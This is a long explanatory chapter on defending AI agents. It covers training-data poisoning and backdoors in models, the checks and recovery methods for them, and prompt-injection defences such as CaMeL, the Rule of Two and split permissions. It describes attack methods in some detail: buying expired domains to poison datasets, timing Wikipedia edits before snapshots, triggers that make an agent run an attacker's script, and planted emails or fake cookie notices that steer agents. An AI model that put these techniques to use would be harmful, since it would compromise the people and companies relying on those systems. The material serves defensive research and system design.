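The studies here measure attacks and filters much more thoroughly than recovery, so a company has little evidence about recovery beyond its own rehearsals. It can plant a harmless false fact, such as an invented delivery day, in a copy of the system and let the agent work for two weeks. Staff then try to remove every trace without being told where the fact has spread. The company can judge how well its records work by counting the entries staff miss and the good ones they delete.

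## Checking training data and models supplied by others

Staff can delete a false note from an agent's memory, but they can't delete a false lesson from the model underneath, because a model keeps no list of what it has learned. During training, software adjusts the parameters θ to reduce the model's average error on a set of examples. If xᵢ is an input and yᵢ is the answer the model should give, the aim is

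min over θ of (1/n) × [loss(f(x₁; θ), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ; θ), yₙ)]

An attacker who adds or alters some of the examples changes this sum, so training moves the parameters towards values that suit the attacker. The training still runs on the developer's own computers, using unaltered code.

Some attackers want to degrade a model, for example by mislabelling so many street images that the delivery vehicle confuses signs of every kind. Testing the model on clean images would reveal this. Others want to change a model's answers on a particular subject, such as one supplier, and testers will find this only if they ask about that supplier. A backdoor is even harder to find because the test would have to include the trigger.

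Data poisoning is also harder to carry out than memory poisoning. An email can reach the purchasing agent's notes within minutes, whereas a planted web page has to be collected by a developer, survive data cleaning and still have an effect after months of training. If it does, every copy of the model is affected, including those used by companies the attacker never contacted. Each poisoned example slightly shifts many parameters, and later examples shift the same parameters again, so deleting a single record can't undo the poisoning.

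### From one bad image to web-scale datasets

In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) attacked a simple classifier that draws a boundary between two classes. The examples nearest the boundary largely determine where it runs, so one well-placed example can move it. They mislabelled an image of a handwritten digit, then altered its pixels step by step in the direction that most increased the classifier's error, retraining the classifier after each step. In their example runs, adding one such image to 100 training images raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%.

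Biggio and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the training data, which they call generally unrealistic. One image in 100 is also a large share. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) reports accuracy losses of up to 29 percentage points on another simple classifier. A developer with a clean test set would notice a loss of that size. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) points out that poisoning can also reach classifiers that developers retrain on data collected during use. If the delivery vehicle's maker retrains on footage from its fleet, anyone on the street can contribute to the training data.

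Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, studied a buyer who pays someone else to train a model or downloads a finished one. They copied US traffic-sign images, pasted a small picture onto the sign in each copy, and added the copies to a detector's training data with false labels. The picture was a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, about the size of a Post-it note. The three detectors, one for each picture, misread 90% to 94% of stop signs bearing the picture as speed-limit signs. On ordinary signs their average accuracy was 87% to 90%, compared with 90% for an honestly trained detector. When the researchers stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, the detector reported a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

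Eykholt and colleagues had to calculate the pattern on their stickers because they were exploiting weaknesses in a model whose training had not been tampered with. An attacker who poisons the training can pick any convenient object and teach the model to respond to it.

The detector with the bomb trigger recognised 76% of ordinary speed-limit signs, while the clean one recognised 88%. The averages hid this gap, but a buyer with separate reference figures for each type of sign might have become suspicious. With the flower trigger, the gap was less than four percentage points.

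Gu and colleagues then retrained the last layers of a poisoned detector on clean images of Swedish signs. The new detector was slightly more accurate on ordinary signs than one built from an unpoisoned model, but when the trigger was present its accuracy fell to 62%, compared with 70% for the other detector. They produced the 25% drop reported in the paper's abstract by also directly strengthening the neurons that responded to the trigger. An attacker who only supplies training data can't do this, because it requires control of the model file.

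An outsider first has to get his examples into somebody else's training set, and Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated the cost of doing this in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Large image collections often consist of web addresses with captions, so an attacker can buy expired domains and replace the images at those addresses. For $60, he could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two popular collections, LAION-400M and COYO-700M, which is about 40,000 images in the smaller one. For $1,000, he could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in any of the ten datasets they examined. Earlier research had shown that 0.01% can be enough for some attacks, but it usually assumed that the attacker could write the captions too, whereas the buyer of a domain controls only the images.

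Carlini and colleagues also found that attackers can plant text in training data through Wikipedia. Volunteers undo vandalism within a few minutes on average, but the official snapshots that developers download are made by copying articles in a predictable order. An attacker can therefore edit an article just before it is copied, so that the correction comes too late for that snapshot. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that attackers can also use public discussion sections on other people's websites. They developed a method for estimating how much planted text remains after web crawling and the developer's cleaning, a step that most earlier studies had ignored.

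### The 250-document study

Until 2025, researchers usually assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the study that challenged this assumption.

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The usual amount of training text was about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents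 into the data at random. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. They trained three models for every combination, 72 in all.

Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The goal was to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. Gibberish does little harm, but researchers can measure it without first turning the model into an assistant. They compared the perplexity of the model's output, which is high when text is unpredictable, on 300 prompts with and without the trigger. If perplexity rose by more than 50, the text was visibly damaged.

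At every model size, 250 poisoned documents raised perplexity by more than 200, while the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. One likely reason the poisoned share matters so little is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to undo what the model learned from the poisoned documents. Larger models also need fewer examples to learn something.

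Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised dataset. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to make GPT-3.5-turbo switch from English to German more than 80% of the time after a trigger, whether the dataset contained 1,000 examples or 100,000. Their fitted curve implies that a hundredfold increase in data raises the number of poisoned examples needed by only about a sixth. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the dataset.

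They did not show that 250 documents can install a complex or dangerous behaviour, or that the number holds for models above 13 billion parameters. They also did not show that the gibberish backdoor survives the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. When they simulated such training on a different model, whose backdoor made it switch to German, the training almost eliminated the backdoor. They also put the documents directly into their own dataset rather than getting them in through the web.

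In its account of the study, Anthropic argues that the attacker's main obstacle was always getting text into the training set, because anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. The obstacle is real, but the experiments give some reason to doubt that one long page would work as well as many separate ones, since the attack needed more poisoned examples when they were bunched together in the same training steps.

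### Harmful behaviours and the choice of examples

*TARE* (2026) repeated the basic finding with different software. The attack reached its full effect at 250 documents, and using more, up to 5,000, made no difference. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) accepted the result but objected that producing gibberish is very different from stealing data, and that the study does not prove 250 documents could install a complex data-stealing behaviour in a leading model.

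Two months later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a harmful behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer through typed commands. The backdoor made the agent issue a command to download and run a script from the attacker's server. The attacker can change what the attack does at any time by rewriting that script, without touching the model again.

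They tried two triggers. One was a rare string of symbols that the attacker has to plant in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which would appear in that company's ordinary work. The table shows the share of prompts for which the finished agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Parameters | Company name in a file path | Planted rare string |
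|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

How the poisoned text was written made a large difference. The documents behind these figures stated the rule as fact in ordinary technical prose, such as a note about a software change. When Hu and colleagues instead used sample conversations in which an assistant carried out the command, the 92.7% figure fell to 3.2%. They suggest that training on clean data overwrites a habit learned by imitation but does not correct what the model has learned as fact.

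However, 0.1% of this dataset amounted to about 500,000 documents. With only 2,500, the largest agent issued the command for 1.4% of the prompts containing the rare string, compared with 20% at the full dose. Both figures come from single training runs. The 2,500 short documents held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 longer ones in the earlier study. With similar amounts of poisoned text, the earlier models reliably produced gibberish, but this agent only occasionally issued the dangerous command. The comparison is rough because the models and the later training differed, and nobody has published the low-dose result for the file-path trigger, which was much stronger. Hu and colleagues have shown that a harmful backdoor can survive clean training, but not that a few hundred documents are enough to create one.

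Research on fine-tuning shows that counting poisoned examples can also mislead a defender. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) kept the number of poisoned examples fixed and varied only which ones they used. The attack's success rate ranged from 3% to 80%, so a test with randomly chosen examples can greatly understate what a careful attacker could do. Poisoned fine-tuning can also leak data. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), 100 poisoned examples made models reproduce parts of their private fine-tuning data, and the attack worked about equally well when the fine-tuning set grew from 2,500 examples to 10,000.

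### Checking the data

The company that buys the purchasing agent rarely sees the data its model was trained on, so it can only ask whether the developer checks that data. But the company can check any examples it uses to fine-tune the model.

A developer should first check a dataset's provenance by establishing where each part came from and comparing every file with its published hash, the cryptographic fingerprint mentioned earlier. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers of the ten datasets, six adopted such checks. Comparing hashes catches images that were replaced after the maintainer listed them, but it also rejects harmless images that a website has merely resized. It can't detect data that was already poisoned when the maintainer calculated the hashes, such as a vandalised Wikipedia snapshot, a planted comment or a contractor's false labels. For snapshots, Carlini and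 colleagues recommend visiting the pages in random order, or waiting long enough to include the moderators' corrections.

Filtering comes next. If a filter removes a share *c* of the poisoned documents and the attacker needs 250 to get through, he has to plant

250 / (1 − c)

A filter that catches 90% of poisoned documents raises the number an attacker must place to 2,500, and one that catches 99% raises it to 25,000. *TARE* describes filtering as adding to the attacker's work, and notes that none of the defence papers it surveyed reports how much it adds. A hundredfold increase is useful because placing documents is the hard part of the attack. But an attacker who can guess how the filter works will write text that passes it. The most effective poison in the experiments by Hu and colleagues was ordinary prose, and with the file-path trigger it contained no strange strings for a filter to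 look for.

Filters that select the most useful examples can even concentrate the poison. *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection* (2026) gives a formula for this effect. Let *r* be the poisoned share of the original pool, and let S_p and S_c be the shares of poisoned and clean examples that the software selects. Poison then becomes E times as common as before, where

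E = S_p / [r·S_p + (1 − r)·S_c]

If the software selects poisoned examples at a higher rate than clean ones, E is greater than 1, and E grows as the poison becomes rarer. In one test with false facts, poison made up 0.5% of the pool and E was 12.81, so about 6.4% of the selected examples were poisoned. A developer can check for this bias by mixing marked examples into the pool and counting how many the software selects.

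### Checking the supplier and the model

Vetting a supplier means asking who trained the original model and on which datasets, who wrote or labelled the fine-tuning examples, and whether the supplier's records are good enough to trace a problem. In 2017, Gu and colleagues examined how people obtained ready-made models and found that an attacker could often have substituted a poisoned one. Digital signatures prevent such substitution.

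A valid signature is little evidence that a model hasn't been poisoned, because the supplier signs the file after training. An honest supplier will unknowingly sign a model that was poisoned by data from the web, and a supplier who is the attacker will sign it too. Vetting suppliers may catch a dishonest or careless one, but it can easily miss a careful one who collected a few hundred poisoned pages among billions.

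A buyer can also search the model for triggers, but trying every phrase is impractical because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word combinations. Souly and colleagues describe more selective methods. Some tools flag improbable strings in the input, some look for neurons or words that abruptly change the model's behaviour, and others are trained on known examples of poisoned and clean models to distinguish between them.

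These tools can miss triggers that don't look odd, such as a company's name in a file path. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), the trigger is an emotional style of writing, so there is no fixed phrase to find. Gu and colleagues compared signs with and without their sticker and identified neurons that responded only to it, but a buyer who doesn't know the trigger can't make that comparison. The search also has to detect the bad behaviour, and a slight preference for one supplier is harder to detect than gibberish.

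Ordinary behavioural tests detect degraded models well but backdoors poorly. In Hu and colleagues' study, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard tests after the first stage of training, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. On an ordinary set of command-line tasks, the poisoned agents never issued the attacker's command. Testers also can't count on finding a backdoor by trying phrases similar to its trigger. Souly and colleagues found that such phrases sometimes set off a backdoor just after the poisoning, but mostly stopped doing so after further training on clean data.

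Tests that use the company's own material are more likely to find a trigger. The company could run the purchasing agent in an isolated copy of its systems, with its real file names and suppliers, repeat each task many times, and look for unexpected tool calls. This might expose a trigger that occurs in its daily work, but it would not expose a rare string that the attacker plans to send later.

The buyer should test the model both before and after any fine-tuning. The earlier test provides a baseline that helps show whether a new fault came from the supplied model or from the fine-tuning examples. But a clean result on the original model doesn't rule out a backdoor. The one that Hu and colleagues planted rarely appeared until the model had learned from clean examples to answer in the format of a conversation. The later test should therefore use the exact version that will go into service.

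### Recovering a poisoned model

Retraining from scratch on cleaned data is the most thorough remedy and usually the most expensive. Computation grows with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data, so a model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much text, takes about 100 times as much computation to retrain. The developer must first find the poisoned documents. If 250 of them remain, the new model may have the same backdoor.

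Developers usually save copies of a model during training, so they can also roll back to a copy made before the poison arrived and continue training from there without it. According to *TARE*, this is exact and takes little compute when all the poison came in one known batch, but takes as much compute as a full retrain when the poison is scattered. If 250 poisoned documents are spread at random through the data, for example, the first appears, on average, after 0.4% of the training, so the last clean copy has learned almost nothing. A buyer can roll back more easily by reinstalling the previous version of the model, but this doesn't help if the supplier trained both versions on the same poisoned data.

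Fine-tuning on clean examples is usually much cheaper but less certain to remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues used 100,000 clean examples to reduce the success rate of one fine-tuned backdoor in Llama 3.1 8B to nearly zero. With GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 examples of German questions answered in English cut the language-switching backdoor's success rate to below 30%, but did not remove it. Souly and colleagues knew what the bad behaviour was, which made it easier to choose corrective examples. Clean training failed to remove the backdoors planted by Hu and colleagues, who were looking for poison that would survive it.

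Fine-tuning can also damage abilities unrelated to the backdoor. After Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on unpoisoned data in one run, its score on a set of easy science questions fell from 95% to 50%, partly because the model no longer answered with just the letter of its choice.

Engineers can confirm that a software patch has removed the faulty lines, but after fine-tuning a model to remove a backdoor, they can confirm only that the triggers they know about no longer work. Retraining in effect produces a new program, which needs a complete set of tests. Rolling back restores an exact earlier file, as it does with software, but discards everything useful the model has learned since. A company that built its own model on a poisoned one has to start again from a clean original and repeat its fine-tuning, because a derived model can inherit the backdoor, as in the Swedish traffic sign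 example.

### Real cases

Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset. The later studies described here are experiments in which researchers poisoned their own data or models. There is better evidence of real attacks on older systems that learn from their users. Elie Bursztein of Google reported in 2018 that spammers had made several large attempts to skew Gmail's filter by marking spam as legitimate.

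The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. A backdoor that nobody has triggered gives no outward sign, and the companies with the most widely used models rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can't check it for poisoning. Attackers also have faster methods, such as emailing the purchasing agent to get it to pay them next week. Poisoning training data better suits an attacker who can wait a year or more and wants to reach many companies at once.

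## Limiting and monitoring what a misled system can do

None of the protections described so far stops every attack, so an operator also has to limit what a successful attack can do. David C suggests assuming that someone who injects a prompt can do anything they could do with direct access to the agent's tools. If the purchasing agent can pay any amount to any account, a stranger who emails it might be able to empty the company's bank account.

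Suppose instead that software outside the model limits the agent to ten orders a day of at most $500 each, all from approved suppliers, and that staff review the orders every five working days. The most a misled agent can spend between reviews is

10 × $500 × 5 = $25,000

This limit holds no matter how persuasive the attacker's email is. The attack success rate still affects how often the company loses money, but not how much it can lose before someone checks.

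Such limits apply principles much older than language models. In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed several for protecting information in computers, including least privilege, refusing access unless a rule allows it, and requiring two keys for an important lock. An agent's safe level of access also depends on what it has read, as in Biba's low-water-mark policy.

### Designs that separate reading from acting

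In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six designs that follow this rule to different degrees, and accept that agents built this way can't do every kind of task.

| Design | How it works | What planted text can't do | What can still go wrong |
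|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Reach the model through a result | The model picks the wrong action for an honest request |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | Add a tool call | Planted text changes the details of a planned call |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Affect how the agent handles other documents | The model misjudges that one document |
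| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text and has no tools | Give the planning model commands | The reading model returns a false value |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the untrusted data | Change the program | The program runs on false values |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the answer from within the request | The request has already shaped an earlier step, such as a database search |

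The purchasing agent could use map-reduce for customer reviews. A model with no tools would read each review separately and return a score from 1 to 5, and ordinary code would take the median. A planted instruction in one review would then affect only that review's score. Someone who posts hundreds of fake reviews could still move the median, as they could if people scored the reviews.

Even a simple division of work between two agents can stop many attacks. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) collected 649 attacks that had worked on a single agent running GPT-5 mini, then split the work between an agent that reads and an agent that acts. Only two of the attacks (0.31%) still succeeded. Keeping one agent but forcing its material into a structured format let 14.18% through, and combining the two measures stopped every attack. However, these attacks were chosen because they worked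 on the single agent. An attacker who knew about the split would target the message passed between the two agents.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, combines the dual-LLM and code-then-execute designs and also labels the data. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) clearly describes CaMeL's parts. Suppose the clerk asks for 500 steel brackets at the price in the supplier's latest email.

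1. A planning model receives the clerk's request but no emails or web pages. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which fetches the email, extracts the price and places the order.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. Only the interpreter can call tools.
3. When the program needs the price, the interpreter gives the email to a second model. This model has no tools and returns a structured value, in this case a number.
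4. The interpreter stores the number with labels that record where it came from and who may read it. The planning model does not see it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code examines the tool, the details of the call and their labels, and allows or denies the call. The interpreter can also ask the user to confirm, according to TechSpot.

If the email contains a hidden command to pay another account, the second model may follow it, but the worst it can do is return a wrong number, because the order of steps was fixed before that model read the email.

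The labels deal with the wrong number. When a program combines two values *a* and *b* into a new value *c*, labels of this kind follow the rule

sources(c) = sources(a) ∪ sources(b)

readers(c) = readers(a) ∩ readers(b)

A value made from two others has all the sources of both, and only people who could read both may read it. A policy for payments could therefore require that an account number come only from the finance department's list. A policy for email could stop the agent from sending a supplier any text derived from the company's confidential price list, even the agent's own summary of it.

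In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) sorted 144 combinations of a banking task and an attack from the AgentDojo benchmark. In 97 of them, the attack needed a tool call that a plan for the user's task would never contain, so holding the system to a fixed plan was generally enough to stop it. In the other 47, the attack could have worked within the plan, and stopping it reliably requires labels and policies.

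Fixing the plan in advance failed in one unexpected way. One user task required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, so the planning model wrote a program that matched each instruction in the file to a tool. In two runs with the policies switched off, an attacker who had altered the file could again choose the agent's actions. A careless request can therefore undo the separation of planning from reading by producing a plan that lets the file determine what the agent does.

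Garby and colleagues also found gaps in how CaMeL tracks labels. For example, a program might set a variable to "rich" and change it to "not rich" only if an account balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the change and the interpreter never marks the variable as secret, even though its value reveals something about the balance. Untrusted text also counted as trusted once it was inserted into a longer piece of text. They built their own agent on a small programming language, with a computer-checked proof that the language tracks labels correctly. The proof covers only the tracking, so the operator must still label each source correctly and write sensible policies.

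CaMeL's policies also apply to one tool call at a time, so they can't naturally express a requirement about the whole task, such as a rule that the agent must resolve or escalate every incident ticket before it finishes. And if a plan lacks a required approval, the agent may not discover this until the last step. Nikolaou and colleagues address both problems by translating the plan into a diagram of possible steps and checking every path through it before the agent calls any tool. If a path breaks a rule, the planning model gets a description of the failure and tries again. Because the check treats loops cautiously, it can reject some safe plans.

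### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable number of tasks. Later tests by other teams had similar results on attacks, but most showed a larger loss of usefulness. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) ran agents with and without CaMeL on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, which covers the operation and maintenance of industrial equipment.

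| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% |

The weakest model lost most of its usefulness, probably because writing a complete program in advance is harder than deciding one step at a time. Stronger models tended to lose less, but not consistently. Claude Fable 5 lost 21 percentage points and GPT-5.5 lost five, a drop small enough to be chance with 112 tasks. On a second benchmark, GPT-5.5 lost more, falling from 86.6% to 73.2%, while Fable 5 fell from 91.1% to 84.4%, not counting tasks it refused. Because the results vary, a company would have to measure the loss on its own tasks.

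*SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL on AgentDojo. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. With the paper's own defence, it completed 59, but a few attacks succeeded. Garby and colleagues tested how much of CaMeL's drop in completed tasks comes from its policies. With the policies off but the two models still separate, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs of the banking tasks when tested with one model and 34 when tested with another. With the policies on, it completed 18 in both cases. These figures are imprecise because the runs covered only 16 tasks, each repeated three times.

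The policies reduce task completion so much because some ordinary tasks require what they forbid. A user who asks an agent to pay the bill in a file wants text from an untrusted file to determine a payment. Garby and colleagues let the planning model mark specific pieces of untrusted data as acceptable before the agent reads them, in a form that a reviewer can inspect. Their agent completed 36 of 48 runs with GPT-5.2, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs across three models. Without these exceptions, the agent completed fewer tasks with both of the models tested that way.

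CaMeL is also slower. *ToolFence* (2026) attributes its "substantial runtime overhead" to the many stages of each task. The planning model writes a program and rewrites it after errors, and the second model processes each untrusted text separately. A few extra seconds would hardly matter when ordering brackets, but they would make the design unusable for steering a vehicle.

### False content that leaves the plan intact

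In both successful attacks on the agent that Garby and colleagues built, the user had asked it to pay whatever a file said to pay, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false bill. The agent followed its plan exactly. According to Garby and colleagues, this case also came up in CaMeL's original evaluation, and CaMeL's designers considered it outside what they were trying to prevent.

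Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give a milder example. An assistant plans to read a user's calendar and email the day's schedule to the user's boss. Text planted in a calendar entry can't add a recipient or a second email, but it can change what the boss reads. If the purchasing agent asks an untrusted page whether brackets are in stock and the page falsely says no, the agent will follow its plan for that case and buy from a more expensive supplier.

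The problem grows when the plan has to cover many situations. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planning model can't see the screen, so it has to plan in advance for each case it can foresee. Its plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four for the AgentDojo tasks. The agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models without this protection.

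An attacker can exploit such a plan by showing the agent something false that makes it follow the branch the attacker wants. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one version, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice. The plan includes dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicks the advertisement and lands on the attacker's website. Labels help less here than with email or payments, because the same click might log in, delete a file or open an advertisement. Foerster and colleagues tried checking the screenshot against the page's underlying code and using a second model for confirmation, but they also designed attacks against both checks.

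Fixing the plan in advance therefore protects against planted instructions much better than against planted facts. To guard against planted facts, the operator still needs the checks described for sensors and memory, or a limit on how much harm a wrong branch of the plan can do.

### The Rule of Two

Not every company can rebuild its agent around an interpreter. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test. Until models can reliably recognise and refuse injected prompts, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

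- A: it processes untrusted inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three properties should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. In Meta's example, a spam message contains instructions for an email assistant to forward the user's private mail. Removing any one of the properties stops the attack. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work without access to private data, or send mail only to trusted recipients.

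The purchasing agent has all three, since it reads strangers' email, has access to the company's contracts and places orders. It could comply by reading email in one session and placing orders in another. But if the second session loads notes that the agent wrote in the first, it also processes untrusted input and breaks the rule, unless the notes are clean.

Meta says that following the rule reduces the severity of the risk deterministically. That is true when ordinary code blocks the property the agent is supposed to lack, but less so when blocking it depends on a person's approval. Meta also acknowledges that the rule does not prevent less serious results of prompt injection, such as misinformation in the agent's answer. For example, an agent that only reads public pages and advises a buyer would comply with the rule but could still repeatedly recommend the wrong supplier.

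### Dividing the purchasing agent

The company can combine these ideas by setting separate permissions for reading, remembering and ordering. Each row of the table describes a separate component with its own login.

| Component | What it can see | What it can do | What the software forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Email, web pages and reviews | Fill in a form with price, quantity in stock and delivery date | Using tools, writing notes |
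| Note keeper | Completed forms, with their sources | Save delivery times and product preferences | Saving payment details or permissions |
| Buyer | The clerk's request, the forms and the approved notes | Propose orders from approved suppliers | Reading raw email, editing the supplier list |
| Payment program (no model) | Orders and the finance department's account list | Pay listed accounts within a limit | Paying any other account |

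The stranger's email about a new bank account fails at several points. The form has no field for an account number, the note keeper can't save one, and the payment program would ignore one anyway. A hidden command to buy a thousand of the wrong brackets also fails, because the buyer takes the product and quantity from the clerk.

A false price or a false claim that an item is out of stock can still get through, since those are facts the buyer needs. The company could compare prices with the last few orders and ask a person about large changes. Separation also makes the agent somewhat less useful. The agent can't follow a supplier's unusual but reasonable request, because the form has no place for it, and somebody has to approve each new supplier.

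Operators can make some steps reversible. The agent could send orders with a right to cancel within a day, and the payment program could hold each payment overnight. Either measure gives staff time to act on a warning that arrives after the order. Neither helps with confidential information, because a company can't take back a price list that a competitor has already read.

### What the Five Eyes agencies recommend

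Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners says organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and should never give them broad or unrestricted access. It also suggests considering other ways to handle repetitive work, including dropping low-value processes. Taken literally, this would allow the purchasing agent to compare prices and draft orders, but probably not to spend money on its own.

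The agencies recommend credentials that expire when the job is done, a fresh check of identity and authority before each privileged action, and a ban on agents changing their own privileges. They recommend that a central service make decisions about permissions. They also recommend limiting how fast an agent can use resources, which slows down both attacks and runaway tasks.

Operators should increase an agent's independence in stages and reduce it again after failures. The purchasing agent could begin by drafting orders, then place small orders with known suppliers, and later handle larger ones. By default, an uncertain agent should stop and refer the matter to a person. The agencies also want agents to keep working in a reduced form when a part fails. For example, if the company suspects the notes, the agent could keep reordering standard items from a fixed list without using them.

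The guidance does not measure how much each recommendation reduces the risk, and a small manufacturer could not adopt all of them. The most cautious recommendation is to restrict agents to low-risk tasks, which is a reasonable starting point given how often adaptive attacks succeed. But an agent's risk also depends on its permissions. An agent that buys brackets from approved suppliers within a $500 limit is much safer than one that buys them with the company's full credit line.

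### Human approval and its limits

The agencies say that people should approve actions that have a high impact or where an error would be serious, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. Otherwise an attacker who could persuade the agent to make a payment could also persuade it that the payment was routine.

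If the purchasing agent places 40 orders a day and a careful check takes three minutes, a manager would need two hours a day to check them all. Spending ten seconds on each order would take less than seven minutes, but the manager would notice little beyond an absurd total. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, and Meta warns of users who confirm blindly. Neither measures this approval fatigue, so their warnings don't show how many bad orders a person would catch.

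As with notes, it makes sense to ask for approval rarely and to have ordinary software build the approval screen. For an order, the screen should show the supplier, the amount, how the order differs from previous ones and which outside text influenced it. CaMeL's labels could identify that text.

The agencies suggest having several agents agree on decisions of moderate importance, and adding a person when the stakes are high. Agreement is weak evidence if the agents run the same model and read the same email, because one attack may mislead them all. It would be stronger evidence if one agent saw only the clerk's request and the proposed order.

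### When the vehicle's sensors disagree

A person can't approve every movement of the delivery vehicle, so the vehicle needs a safe state it can reach on its own, which engineers call a minimal risk condition. For a road vehicle, this is usually a stop at the roadside. But stopping on a railway crossing or in a fast lane may be more dangerous than driving on, so the vehicle needs a sequence of responses.

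Slowing down comes first. Suppose the sensors that still agree can see clearly for a distance *d*, the vehicle takes a time *t* to react, and it brakes at a rate *b*. Its speed *v* is low enough to stop within view if

v·t + v²/(2b) ≤ d

A vehicle with a 20-metre view, a half-second reaction time and braking of 4 metres per second squared has a highest safe speed of about 39 km/h. If the view shrinks to 10 metres, that speed falls to about 26 km/h. The vehicle can apply this rule without determining whether an attacker, fog or a broken sensor caused the disagreement.

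If the disagreement continues, the vehicle can look for a place to pull over, and if it can't find one, stop gently with its hazard lights on. The search must not depend on the suspect sensor. If the satellite position is in doubt, the vehicle shouldn't use it to find a lay-by on its map, but it can look for the edge of the road with its cameras and lidar.

An attacker may want the vehicle to stop, so the operator also needs a safe way to get it moving again. A remote employee who sees the camera image will probably recognise a stop sign with stickers on it, but could not tell from a map that the position shown was spoofed. The remote connection gives attackers another way to attack the vehicle, but authentication and encryption protect it well because genuine commands come from a sender that the vehicle can verify.

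Emergency braking should stay in a separate component that the route planner can't switch off. If the vehicle uses a language-capable model to interpret unusual scenes, the model's output could be allowed to lower the vehicle's speed but never to raise it. A misleading sign could then delay a delivery but couldn't make the vehicle drive into a crossing. Other machines have less safe fallbacks than slowing down. A drone that hovers uses up its battery, and the attacker may capture one that lands.

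### Why a misled system is hard to notice

Monitoring tools usually look for signs of an intruder, such as a login from a strange country or a program asking for files it may not read, but a misled agent uses its own login and permissions. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential doesn't in itself establish which actions are authorised. A monitor would need access to the user's request and would have to assess whether the agent's action serves it, which is much harder than checking a password.

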